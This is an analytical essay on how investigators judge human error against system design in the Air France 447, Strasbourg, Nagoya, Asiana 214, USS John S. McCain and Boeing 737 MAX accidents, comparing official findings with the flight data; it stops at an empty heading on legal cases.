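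The crew died, so investigators could not interview them. The flight recorders preserved the pilots' words and inputs, but not where they were looking, what the weather radar showed or the speed on the junior copilot's display. Investigators can fill some of these gaps by recreating the displays and interviewing pilots who survived similar failures. They can then be fairly certain what the crew could have seen, but less certain what the crew noticed, and they must mostly infer what the crew believed. A report should make clear which of these it is describing. A surviving crew could have helped, but they would also have known how the flight ended, and operators tend to blame themselves for accidents they could not have prevented.

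The principle must also apply to people outside the cockpit. In the autumn of 2008, Air France's managers knew of several similar incidents, but all had ended safely, and the pilots they interviewed had not described an immediate danger. Madec called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", but the managers' decision not to treat the problem as urgent made sense to them, just as the climb may have made sense to the junior copilot. The main difference is that the managers could have found out more, because they had months to consult engineers and flight data, while he had 46 seconds before the plane began to stall.

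## Examining displays and controls: mode confusion accidents

When Flight 447 lost its speed readings, it switched to a flight control law in which it could stall, and the junior copilot may not have realized this. That law was a mode, a machine state that determines what the controls do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television instead, because the remote was in TV mode.

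A mode error is an action that would have been right if the machine had been in a different mode. A simple device usually stays in one mode until someone changes it. Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in a NASA report, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, that a modern autopilot can also change modes by itself. It may do so when the plane reaches a target altitude or flies too slowly, so pilots can make an error by doing nothing.

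The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods cite a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, in which a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the plane was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected earlier, the new selection put the autopilot into a mode that descends with the engines at idle. The crew discovered the mode change about ten seconds before impact.

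A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. A finding that the crew "failed to monitor the mode" addresses only the person's error and leaves out the machine's design.

### Wartime origins

Treating "pilot error" as a design question goes back to the Second World War. American pilots who had just landed B-17 bombers kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and almost identical. Pilots of the C-47 transport, which had a different arrangement, did not make this mistake. Chapanis suggested putting a small wheel on the landing gear control and a wedge on the flap control so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

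In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analyzed 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls. In about half, the pilot had confused one control with another. Fitts and Jones argued that better-designed controls could prevent many errors that people had blamed on pilots.

The comparison with the C-47 makes Chapanis's argument persuasive. If carelessness had been the main cause, pilots should have made the mistake in both planes. But changing a control's shape helps less when one knob has two functions.

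### Strasbourg: an angle or a rate

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach from the other direction but changed their plan when the controller warned of a delay. The captain briefed a 3.3-degree descent.

The A320's autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a descent rate. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and used a button to switch between them.

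| Mode | What the window showed | What the plane would do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | Descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute |
| Vertical speed | -33 | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute |

The plane descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the captain remarked after about 30 seconds that they needed to watch the descent. The plane hit the mountain about 15 seconds later. Besides the decimal point, the window had a label for the active mode, and each pilot's main display showed both the mode and the actual rate of descent.

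The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not establish why the plane descended so fast. The commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel had malfunctioned. Mode confusion is therefore the leading hypothesis for this crash, although people often cite it as fact.

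The commission's central finding was that the crew had not corrected the abnormal descent. The two pilots, who had never flown together before, communicated poorly. They left out required callouts, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320.

The Commission of Investigation also criticized the design, writing in its recommendations that the control seemed "by its very nature" to favor mix-ups and that the main display did not give pilots the best chance of noticing them. It had first recommended changes to the interface a month after the crash. A later modification made the window show vertical speed with four digits, so that "-33" became "-3300". This change was worth making whether or not the crew had misread the window, because future crews could misread it.

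The plane also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when a plane is in danger of flying into the ground. France did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after tests in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not installed it.

### Nagoya: pilot against autopilot

On April 26, 1994, the copilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was manually flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which engages a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing. Thrust increased and the plane rose above its approach path. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to disengage the mode, but it stayed on.

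The crew then engaged the autopilot, which tried to climb while the copilot pushed the control wheel forward to descend. His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot countered by tilting the whole horizontal stabilizer, to which the elevators are attached, as far nose-up as it would go. For a while the two movements roughly canceled out, and the plane kept descending.

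The display correctly showed the go-around mode, but no alarm directly warned the crew that the stabilizer had moved so far. As the plane slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around. The plane climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. (MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, also moved the stabilizer against the pilots, but pushed the nose down.)

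*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, attributed the crash to a chain of factors. The crew triggered the lever, engaged the autopilot in the wrong mode, kept pushing against it, and recovered badly. But the commission also found that a pilot could trigger the lever while using the throttles normally, that the missing alarm was a cause, and that Airbus's manual was unclear about what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot.

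Airbus already had a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode. It had recommended the change to airlines but not required it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this plane. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* names both companies, as the report does, but the word "blames" turns a finding about causes into one about fault.

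The evidence against the crew is stronger here than at Strasbourg in one respect, because they knew which mode they were in. But they seem not to have understood what the autopilot would do in that mode if they pushed against it. An investigator who checked only that the display showed the correct mode would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle on hold

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

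The plane was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But the target altitude on the panel was set to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around, and the plane was already below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the throttles to idle and lowered the nose. He expected the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, to hold the 137 knots he had selected.

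| What the pilots do | What the autothrottle does next | Does it hold the selected speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Descend on autopilot in vertical speed mode | Adjusts thrust | Yes |
| Select flight level change while below the target altitude | Adds thrust to climb | No, the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose |
| Disconnect the autopilot and pull the throttles to idle during that climb | Goes into "hold" and leaves the throttles alone | No |
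| Then turn off one of the two flight directors | Stays in hold | No |
| Turn off both flight directors instead | Returns to speed mode | Yes |

The pilots turned off one flight director, as in the fourth row. The plane slowed to about 103 knots. The 777's autothrottle could normally switch itself on if the plane became too slow, but not in hold mode. The display showed "hold" and the falling speed, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. They started to go around below 100 feet, too late to avoid the crash.

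The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed, and went around too late. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, fatigue, and the instructor's poor supervision.

That ranking is defensible, because a pilot on final approach has to watch the speed no matter what is controlling it, and the crew had a clear view of the runway. But pilots had a reason to rely on the autothrottle, which protected against low speed in most modes but not in this one.

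### What pilots know about their modes

Two decades earlier, Sarter and Woods had found that pilots often misunderstood this kind of automation. They surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for examples of times the automation had surprised them, and 135 replied. The pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and another 38 about how the autopilot calculated and followed a vertical path. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

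The two researchers then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder:

- Asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the throttles forward again.
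- Only five could name both of the mode indications that should appear during takeoff.
- Only three knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode after the plane had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and seven knew none. A pilot might need to do this quickly to avoid another plane.

The takeoff result may overstate the danger, because the pilots only described what they would do. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would think of this in time.

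Experienced pilots made some errors less often. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed clearly on only three tasks. Routine flying evidently gives pilots little practice with rare situations, so an operator's total hours are a poor guide to whether they understood a particular mode.

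After several accidents, including Nagoya, the FAA worked with foreign regulators, manufacturers and airlines to study the problem. Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, found weaknesses in how crews understood automation and kept track of what it was doing. These weaknesses existed to varying degrees across the manufacturers and airlines it examined, which makes it hard to attribute mode confusion to one company's design or one airline's pilots. The report made 51 recommendations on design, training and regulation.

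### The USS John S. McCain

Mode confusion also happens at sea. Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was in heavy traffic near Singapore. The helmsman was having trouble controlling both steering and speed, so the commanding officer ordered the crew to move the speed controls to the next station. The sailor who made the transfer accidentally moved the steering as well.

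The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. According to ISHN's *NTSB collision that killed ten sailors was due to insufficient training*, the ship could be steered the whole time, but from the other station. The crew was using a backup manual mode that lacked the usual safeguard against accidental transfers, so one station could take over steering without the other's agreement.

The sailors also slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which helped turn the ship left. PortNews reports that a brief rudder command from a backup steering compartment added to the turn. The destroyer crossed into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

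The Navy disciplined several officers and crew members. The commanding officer pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, according to Professional Mariner, and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Fifteen months later, the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, saying it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the bridge team's loss of situation awareness and failure to follow emergency procedures as contributing factors. In the San Francisco accident, by contrast, the board had included the crew's errors in the probable cause and listed training among the contributing factors.

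PassageMaker also reproduces the board's findings that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely and that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. Without a written procedure to follow, the sailors are harder to fault than the officers who were responsible for training. The commanding officer also chose to rearrange the controls while other ships were close by.

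A Navy survey found that personnel preferred physical throttles, and the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that the Navy planned to start installing them in 2020. Physical throttles make it easier for a sailor to see and feel that the two shafts have different settings. They would not by themselves prevent an accidental transfer of steering, which also depends on the software and the procedure.

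### How to examine an interface

These accidents suggest a method that an investigator can use on almost any automated system. The investigator first makes a small table of modes and transitions, like the one for Asiana 214, including changes that the automation makes by itself and what the display shows after each one. The investigator then looks for rows where a familiar action has an unusual result or where two modes look alike. For the McCain, the table would show that transferring steering required agreement from both stations in the normal mode but not in the backup mode.

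The table shows what the operator could have worked out with enough time. To see what the operator had time to work out, the investigator should replay the recorded data on the same displays at normal speed. At Strasbourg, the replay would cover about 45 seconds, when the pilots were also lining up with the runway. It should show the position, size and duration of each indication. A replay can also reveal when a control is separated from the display that confirms its setting. In slides about a simulator study of Boeing 747-400 pilots, Mumaw (2000) noted that pilots select modes on one panel and confirm them on another display, which can lead to inadequate monitoring.

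The next step is to search for earlier incidents, including ones in which nobody was hurt. At least two preceded the Strasbourg accident. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes A320 crews at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 who intended to descend at three degrees but had the autopilot in vertical speed mode. The Gatwick crew abandoned the approach when the ground proximity alarm sounded, and the San Diego crew noticed the error after about ten seconds.

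Nagoya also had a precedent in 1991, when the pilots of an Interflug Airbus A310 struggled against its autopilot over Moscow and the plane stalled four times before they regained control. Before the Asiana crash, an FAA test pilot had objected to similar autothrottle behavior while testing the Boeing 787. Such records show that someone knew of the hazard, which matters for judging the manufacturer as well as the crew. Finding no earlier incidents proves less, because a crew that quickly corrects a mistake may never report it.

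Finally, the investigator can give the task to qualified people who don't know the outcome. Johnson and Pritchett did this with 12 airline pilots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told the pilots the experiment was a test of a new way of landing in low visibility. Each pilot flew three normal approaches in a simulator and asked an experimenter acting as copilot to set the descent angle. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed instead, and the plane descended at 3,200 feet per minute.

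| What the pilot did | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed immediately and had the mode corrected | 1 |
| Took over after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took over after losing about 2,800 feet, about 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Did not act before hitting the ground | 4 |

At Strasbourg, the plane lost about 2,400 feet before it hit the mountain, so ten of the 12 would have acted too late. All 12 had commented on the high rate of descent. Some asked for a shallower angle or for speed brakes, without realizing that the plane was in the wrong mode, and others thought the steep descent was necessary to follow the angle they had requested. Only two noticed the mode labels, both after they had taken action.

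Johnson and Pritchett's experiment is useful but limited evidence that the Strasbourg crew's failure to react was not unusual. None of the 12 pilots had flown an A320 or used the transparent head-up display they relied on. They had no real copilot to check the mode, and the experimenter made the wrong selection for them, so the study tested whether pilots would notice the error, not how often they would make it. Johnson and Pritchett also did not test a clearer display for comparison. To find out whether the two-digit window mattered, an investigator would give half the pilots the old window and half the new one.

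### Most crews cope

One objection is that thousands of crews have used these modes without crashing. On this view, a design that confusing would have caused many more accidents, so the crews that crashed must have been worse than the rest.

Automation as a whole has probably made flying safer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), written by a US group of government and industry experts, called it "very positive for safety". The group collected 480 incident and accident reports and studied 50 in detail. In all 50, the pilots could not get the plane back on its intended path promptly. The group attributed this to poor training and knowledge of the system, and to automation that did not suit the situation. But it chose those 50 because they involved problems with modes and speed or altitude, so they can't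 show how often crews cope with such problems.

Counting accidents can't show it either, because the Gatwick and San Diego crews would both count as successes. Suppose pilots select the right descent mode in 99.99 percent of approaches. A fleet that makes a million approaches a year would still have 100 wrong selections. A clearer window that reduced these to ten would be worthwhile even if crews had caught all 100.

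The objection still has some force, especially for Asiana 214. Airlines had flown the 777 for 18 years without a fatal crash, and the weather was clear enough that the crew could have prevented this one by watching their speed. The Strasbourg crew also skipped checks that might have saved them, but two earlier crews had probably made the same mistake, and most of the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's study also reacted too late. The objection is weakest for the sailors at the McCain's controls, because the Navy had not adequately trained them or given them written instructions for the transfer that went wrong.

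## Testing the designer's assumptions about people: the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show regulators what would happen if parts of it failed, which often depends on how the pilots respond. If the manufacturer expects pilots to notice a fault quickly and correct it, it can rate the fault as less serious, and the rules then require fewer safeguards. Investigators can compare this prediction about human behavior with what the pilots actually did.

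Boeing predicted how pilots would respond to MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold. Boeing later extended it to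 lower speeds.

The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one of them at a time, so a single false reading could set it off.

Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. Two uncorrected activations of that size would have moved the stabilizer fully nose-down. If the sensor was permanently broken, the pilots had to undo every activation or cut the electric power to the stabilizer with a pair of cutout switches. After cutting the power, they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand.

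### Three flights with a false reading

The first crew to face this problem landed safely. The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same plane flew to Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS lowered the nose several times. The crew trimmed it back each time, then noticed that the plane was trimming itself. The captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and cut it again. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

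The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings, but he did not record the stick shaker or the use of the stabilizer procedure in the maintenance log. The mechanics and the next crew therefore did not know the most useful facts about the flight. Indonesia's investigators listed the omission among the contributing factors, as reproduced by BAAA, an archive of air accidents.

On Flight 610 the next morning, the same sensor gave the same false reading. The first officer asked the controller for the plane's altitude and speed, so the crew evidently doubted their instruments. They trimmed against the first two MCAS activations, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the activations stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it but did not fully undo the last few activations, which came after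 the captain handed the controls to the first officer. Their electric trim kept working, so they cannot have used the cutout switches.

The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. The table below is based on recorder data in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). Times are in seconds after the left sensor failed, just after takeoff.

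| Time | What the plane did | What the crew did | Stabilizer setting afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stick shaker started | The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8 | 5.6 |
| 12–39 | The autopilot failed to engage twice, then engaged | The captain kept calling for the autopilot | About 5.6 |
| 61–72 | The autopilot disconnected | The crew retracted the flaps | 4.6 |
| 76–85 | MCAS activated | The captain pulled back with a force of about 90 pounds | 2.1 |
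| 90 | | He trimmed nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 98–113 | MCAS activated again | He trimmed nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 114 | | The crew used the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 157 | The speed passed the 340-knot limit | Both pilots called out the speed | 2.3 |
| 183–192 | | The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working | 2.3 |
| 267 | | The crew turned the power back on and trimmed very briefly | 2.3 |
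| 277–282 | MCAS activated for the last time | Both pilots pulled | 1.0 |
| 300 | The recording ended in a steep dive | | |

The crew cut the power with the stabilizer still at 2.3 units, halfway between neutral and fully nose-down. The captain's nine seconds of trimming had undone the second activation but very little of the first. At the rate the stabilizer was moving, about 11 more seconds of trimming would have brought it back to 4.6. Instead, the pilots had to hold the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds for more than two minutes.

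The pilots also came close to diagnosing the failure. At 250 seconds the captain, checking a caution light, said "left alpha vane", the name of the sensor that had failed. But the light was for the sensor's heater, and no message linked the sensor to the stick shaker, the false speeds or the trim.

### The assumptions behind a "major" rating

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the same rating Airbus had given the loss of airspeed readings before the Flight 447 accident. The rating meant Boeing expected reduced control or a higher workload for the crew, not a catastrophe. Both ratings depended on pilots carrying out a procedure.

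Boeing told the NTSB which assumptions it had used, and the three flights provide a rough test of them.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots will readily recognize an unwanted input and can counter it with the normal controls | All three crews countered it at first, but the crew that landed needed several activations to notice that the plane was trimming itself |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | On the Ethiopian flight, the nose came up only when both pilots pulled |
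| Pilots will immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls | The Lion Air crews did so repeatedly; the Ethiopian captain trimmed for two seconds, then nine |
| Pilots will follow the procedure they have memorized | One crew did so after several activations, one apparently never did, and one did so with the stabilizer still far nose-down |

The memorized procedure was for a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS moved the stabilizer for about nine seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed, so each time their correction seemed to work. The 737's older speed trim system also turned the trim wheel during normal flight, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself.

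Boeing had checked its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it tested only part of the failure. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. They did not get the stick shaker or the warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, because Boeing had not simulated a failed sensor. The accident crews had to deal with several problems at once instead of one, and some of them suggested a stall.

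The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. It made seven recommendations, all to the FAA, including a review of the same assumptions on other airliners and displays that show pilots which of several warnings to deal with first.

The finding is strong evidence that the test was incomplete. It doesn't show that a complete test would have led to a higher rating, because the NTSB reported no simulator trials of its own. Boeing's assumptions were also consistent with FAA guidance. The FAA told manufacturers they could assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, but it didn't clearly explain how to allow for several alarms at once. The FAA was therefore partly responsible for the weakness in Boeing's method.

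Boeing had some evidence against its prediction. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A test pilot should do better than most pilots, so this slow response was a good reason to test more people, even though a single case proves little about pilots in general.

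Other investigators can do the same by asking the manufacturer for its hazard assessment and picking out every safeguard that relies on a person to act. For each one, they need to know how quickly the person had to act, whom the manufacturer tested, and whether the test included all the signals that the real fault would produce. If the manufacturer later changed the system, they should check whether it repeated the test. After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots reassess the hazard and kept the same rating, but it still hadn't simulated the sensor failure.

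### What pilots were told

Before the first crash, Boeing told pilots almost nothing about MCAS. According to Indonesia's final report, quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". The House committee found that Boeing had removed references to it. Boeing maintained that pilots didn't need to know why the stabilizer was moving, since the runaway procedure was the same for any cause. That would have been reasonable if pilots could reliably recognize an MCAS failure as a runaway.

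The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on Lion Air's plane. Boeing said the alert was not essential for flying. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports the Indonesian investigators' view that, without the alert, the previous crew could not record that the sensor was faulty. The alert might therefore have helped the mechanics more than the pilots.

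The Ethiopian crew had more warning. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting the power. The Ethiopian crew needed to take this step, but the note presented it as an option rather than an instruction.

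Boeing also sent airlines a description of MCAS that month, but whether it reached this crew is less certain. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the airline could not confirm that its crews had read and understood the bulletin. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, but his last simulator check was on October 1, 2018, before the Lion Air crash. The first officer had only 361 hours in total. He suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, so he seems to have known at least the main instruction.

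### Boeing, the critics and two official reports

Many people blamed the pilots and airlines for the crashes. At a hearing in May 2019, Representative Sam Graves of Missouri, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. That September, the writer and former pilot William Langewiesche argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that the crashes revealed a failure of basic flying skill. He also harshly criticized Lion Air's maintenance and training.

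Boeing's own statements varied. In November 2018 it stressed that the crew on the plane's previous flight had used the runaway stabilizer procedure, and noted that Indonesia's investigators had not said in their preliminary report whether the accident crew had. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that false readings had activated MCAS in both accidents and said it was Boeing's job to remove the risk. Later that month he told reporters that Boeing's safety analysis included the actions pilots would take, and that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. The NTSB would criticize the same assumption about pilots' actions in September, but Muilenburg attributed the mismatch between that assumption and what happened to the pilots. In October, Boeing (2019) commended Indonesia's investigators for their work on the final report.

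That report supports the critics on some points. Indonesia's safety committee, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) and other summaries, these included Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots and its reliance on one sensor, but also maintenance and crew performance. The KNKT found that the pilots had struggled with manual flying, checklists and communication, and had shown the same weaknesses earlier in training.

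However, one of the maintenance failures occurred in the United States. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, miscalibrated the sensor, and Lion Air's mechanics later installed it without detecting the error. The FAA revoked the shop's repair certificate on the day the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, was much narrower. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the report's single probable cause, which begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" and later mentions an "unrecoverable activation system". All ten contributing factors also concerned MCAS or Boeing. Africanews (2022) reports that the head of the investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems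 with MCAS early enough.

The NTSB and France's BEA had both taken part in the investigation, and both objected to the Ethiopian report. They agreed with its account of MCAS's role. But the NTSB (2022) wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust. It took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the Ethiopians had left them out of the report. The BEA was more concerned with what the crew did before MCAS first activated. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) says the BEA asked for five more contributing factors, including the failure to use the procedures for a possible stall and for unreliable airspeed, and the captain's insistence on engaging the autopilot.

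Some of these investigators had ties to organizations with a stake in the findings. The American team's advisers included Boeing and the FAA, which had designed and certified MCAS. Ethiopia's bureau, which answers to the country's transport ministry, had the state-owned Ethiopian Airlines and the Ethiopian aviation regulator as its technical advisers. As one might expect from these advisers, the Ethiopian report listed no failing by the crew or the airline among the causes, while the American comments emphasized the crew's performance. These ties don't disprove anyone's findings. The BEA's support for the NTSB carries more weight than another American opinion would, because France is home to Boeing's main competitor and had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

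### Comparing the explanations with the flight data

The Ethiopian finding is right about the central fact, which is that MCAS produced the nose-down movements because of a false reading from one sensor. Without MCAS, the crew would have had an active stick shaker and false airspeed readings, but they could have controlled the plane.

The word "unrecoverable" fits only the last 20 seconds of the flight, when the nose kept falling after the final MCAS activation even though the pilots were pulling with a force of up to 110 or 180 pounds (the report gives both figures). Ethiopia's investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, that the forces were "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members". But between using the cutout switches and turning the power back on, the two pilots climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield, so they could manage the forces, with great effort,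 while MCAS was off. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had recovered from the same kind of failure.

The NTSB's point about trim is equally well supported, since the captain had working trim switches and stopped using them too early. Its point about thrust is partly right. The engines stayed close to takeoff power for most of the flight, and the plane passed its speed limit less than a minute after the crew used the cutout switches. Faster airflow over the stabilizer makes the trim wheel harder to turn by hand, so the speed probably helps explain why the first officer's attempt failed. Pilots also reduce thrust in ordinary flying, and doing so requires no knowledge of MCAS.

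But the captain's display gave him little reason to slow down. The false sensor reading had pushed his displayed minimum safe speed above the 340-knot maximum, so the display showed no safe speed at all. The stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, was also active. The autothrottle had stopped receiving valid commands, but the display still showed "ARM", with no explicit alert. The first officer's side showed correct values, and both pilots said the word "speed", so they had enough information to suspect the problem. Applying the substitution test here means judging whether other crews would have worked it out in time.

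The BEA is also right about the first 76 seconds. The captain lowered the nose when the stick shaker started, but that was the only part of the stall procedure the crew carried out, according to FlightGlobal's report on the BEA's comments. They left the autothrottle on, and nobody called for a checklist. The BEA relied on engineering simulations to show that the crew would have seen messages about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. No one mentions these messages in the published transcript, but this is weak evidence that they were absent, and the NTSB had complained that an earlier version of the transcript was incomplete.

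These early omissions mattered mainly because MCAS could activate only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off. On Lion Air 610, the activations stopped while the flaps were extended. A crew that treated the stick shaker as a possible stall would have had a reason to leave the flaps extended. On an older 737, though, retracting them with a faulty sensor would not have triggered anything like MCAS. The crew therefore missed a chance to avoid the accident, as the BEA argues, but the design also allowed an ordinary step after takeoff to turn a false alarm into an emergency.

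The BEA also complained that the Ethiopian report had not analyzed why the crew acted as they did, in relation to their training, their experience and the airline's organization. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta and Airbus, made a similar criticism in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, saying "the plaintiffs' bar must be happy" with the focus on Boeing. Leaving the crew out of a report's list of causes spares the airline from explaining why a captain hadn't been back in a simulator since the first crash, even if it can seem kind to the crew.

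The NTSB (2023) also disputed two of the Ethiopian investigators' factual findings. The investigators attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults dating from the plane's production, but the NTSB said the sensor had most likely hit a bird and lost its vane, the part that turns in the wind. The sensor's reading jumped from about 36 degrees to 74.5 in three-quarters of a second, which fits a sudden break well, but the recorder data alone can't rule out an electrical fault. The cause matters little for judging MCAS, because birds and electrical faults are both ordinary hazards and a single sensor is vulnerable to either. The NTSB also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent airlines the information four months before the crash. That correction is fair, but a bulletin sent to an airline doesn't necessarily prepare its pilots.

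The critics' claim about American pilots is harder to test, because no American airline had this failure on a MAX. Their best evidence is the crew that landed, but that crew flew for Lion Air, one of the airlines the critics held in low regard, and had a third pilot to help. Although one success in three flights shows that the failure was survivable, it does not support a "major" rating, which required nearly every crew to succeed, including tired and inexperienced ones.

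Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA's summary of its review (2022) lists the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated activation as the second. Regulators also required simulator training for pilots. The changes addressed both software and training, the two sides of the dispute, although the new software would have prevented these two accidents even with the old training.

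### What the legal cases decided

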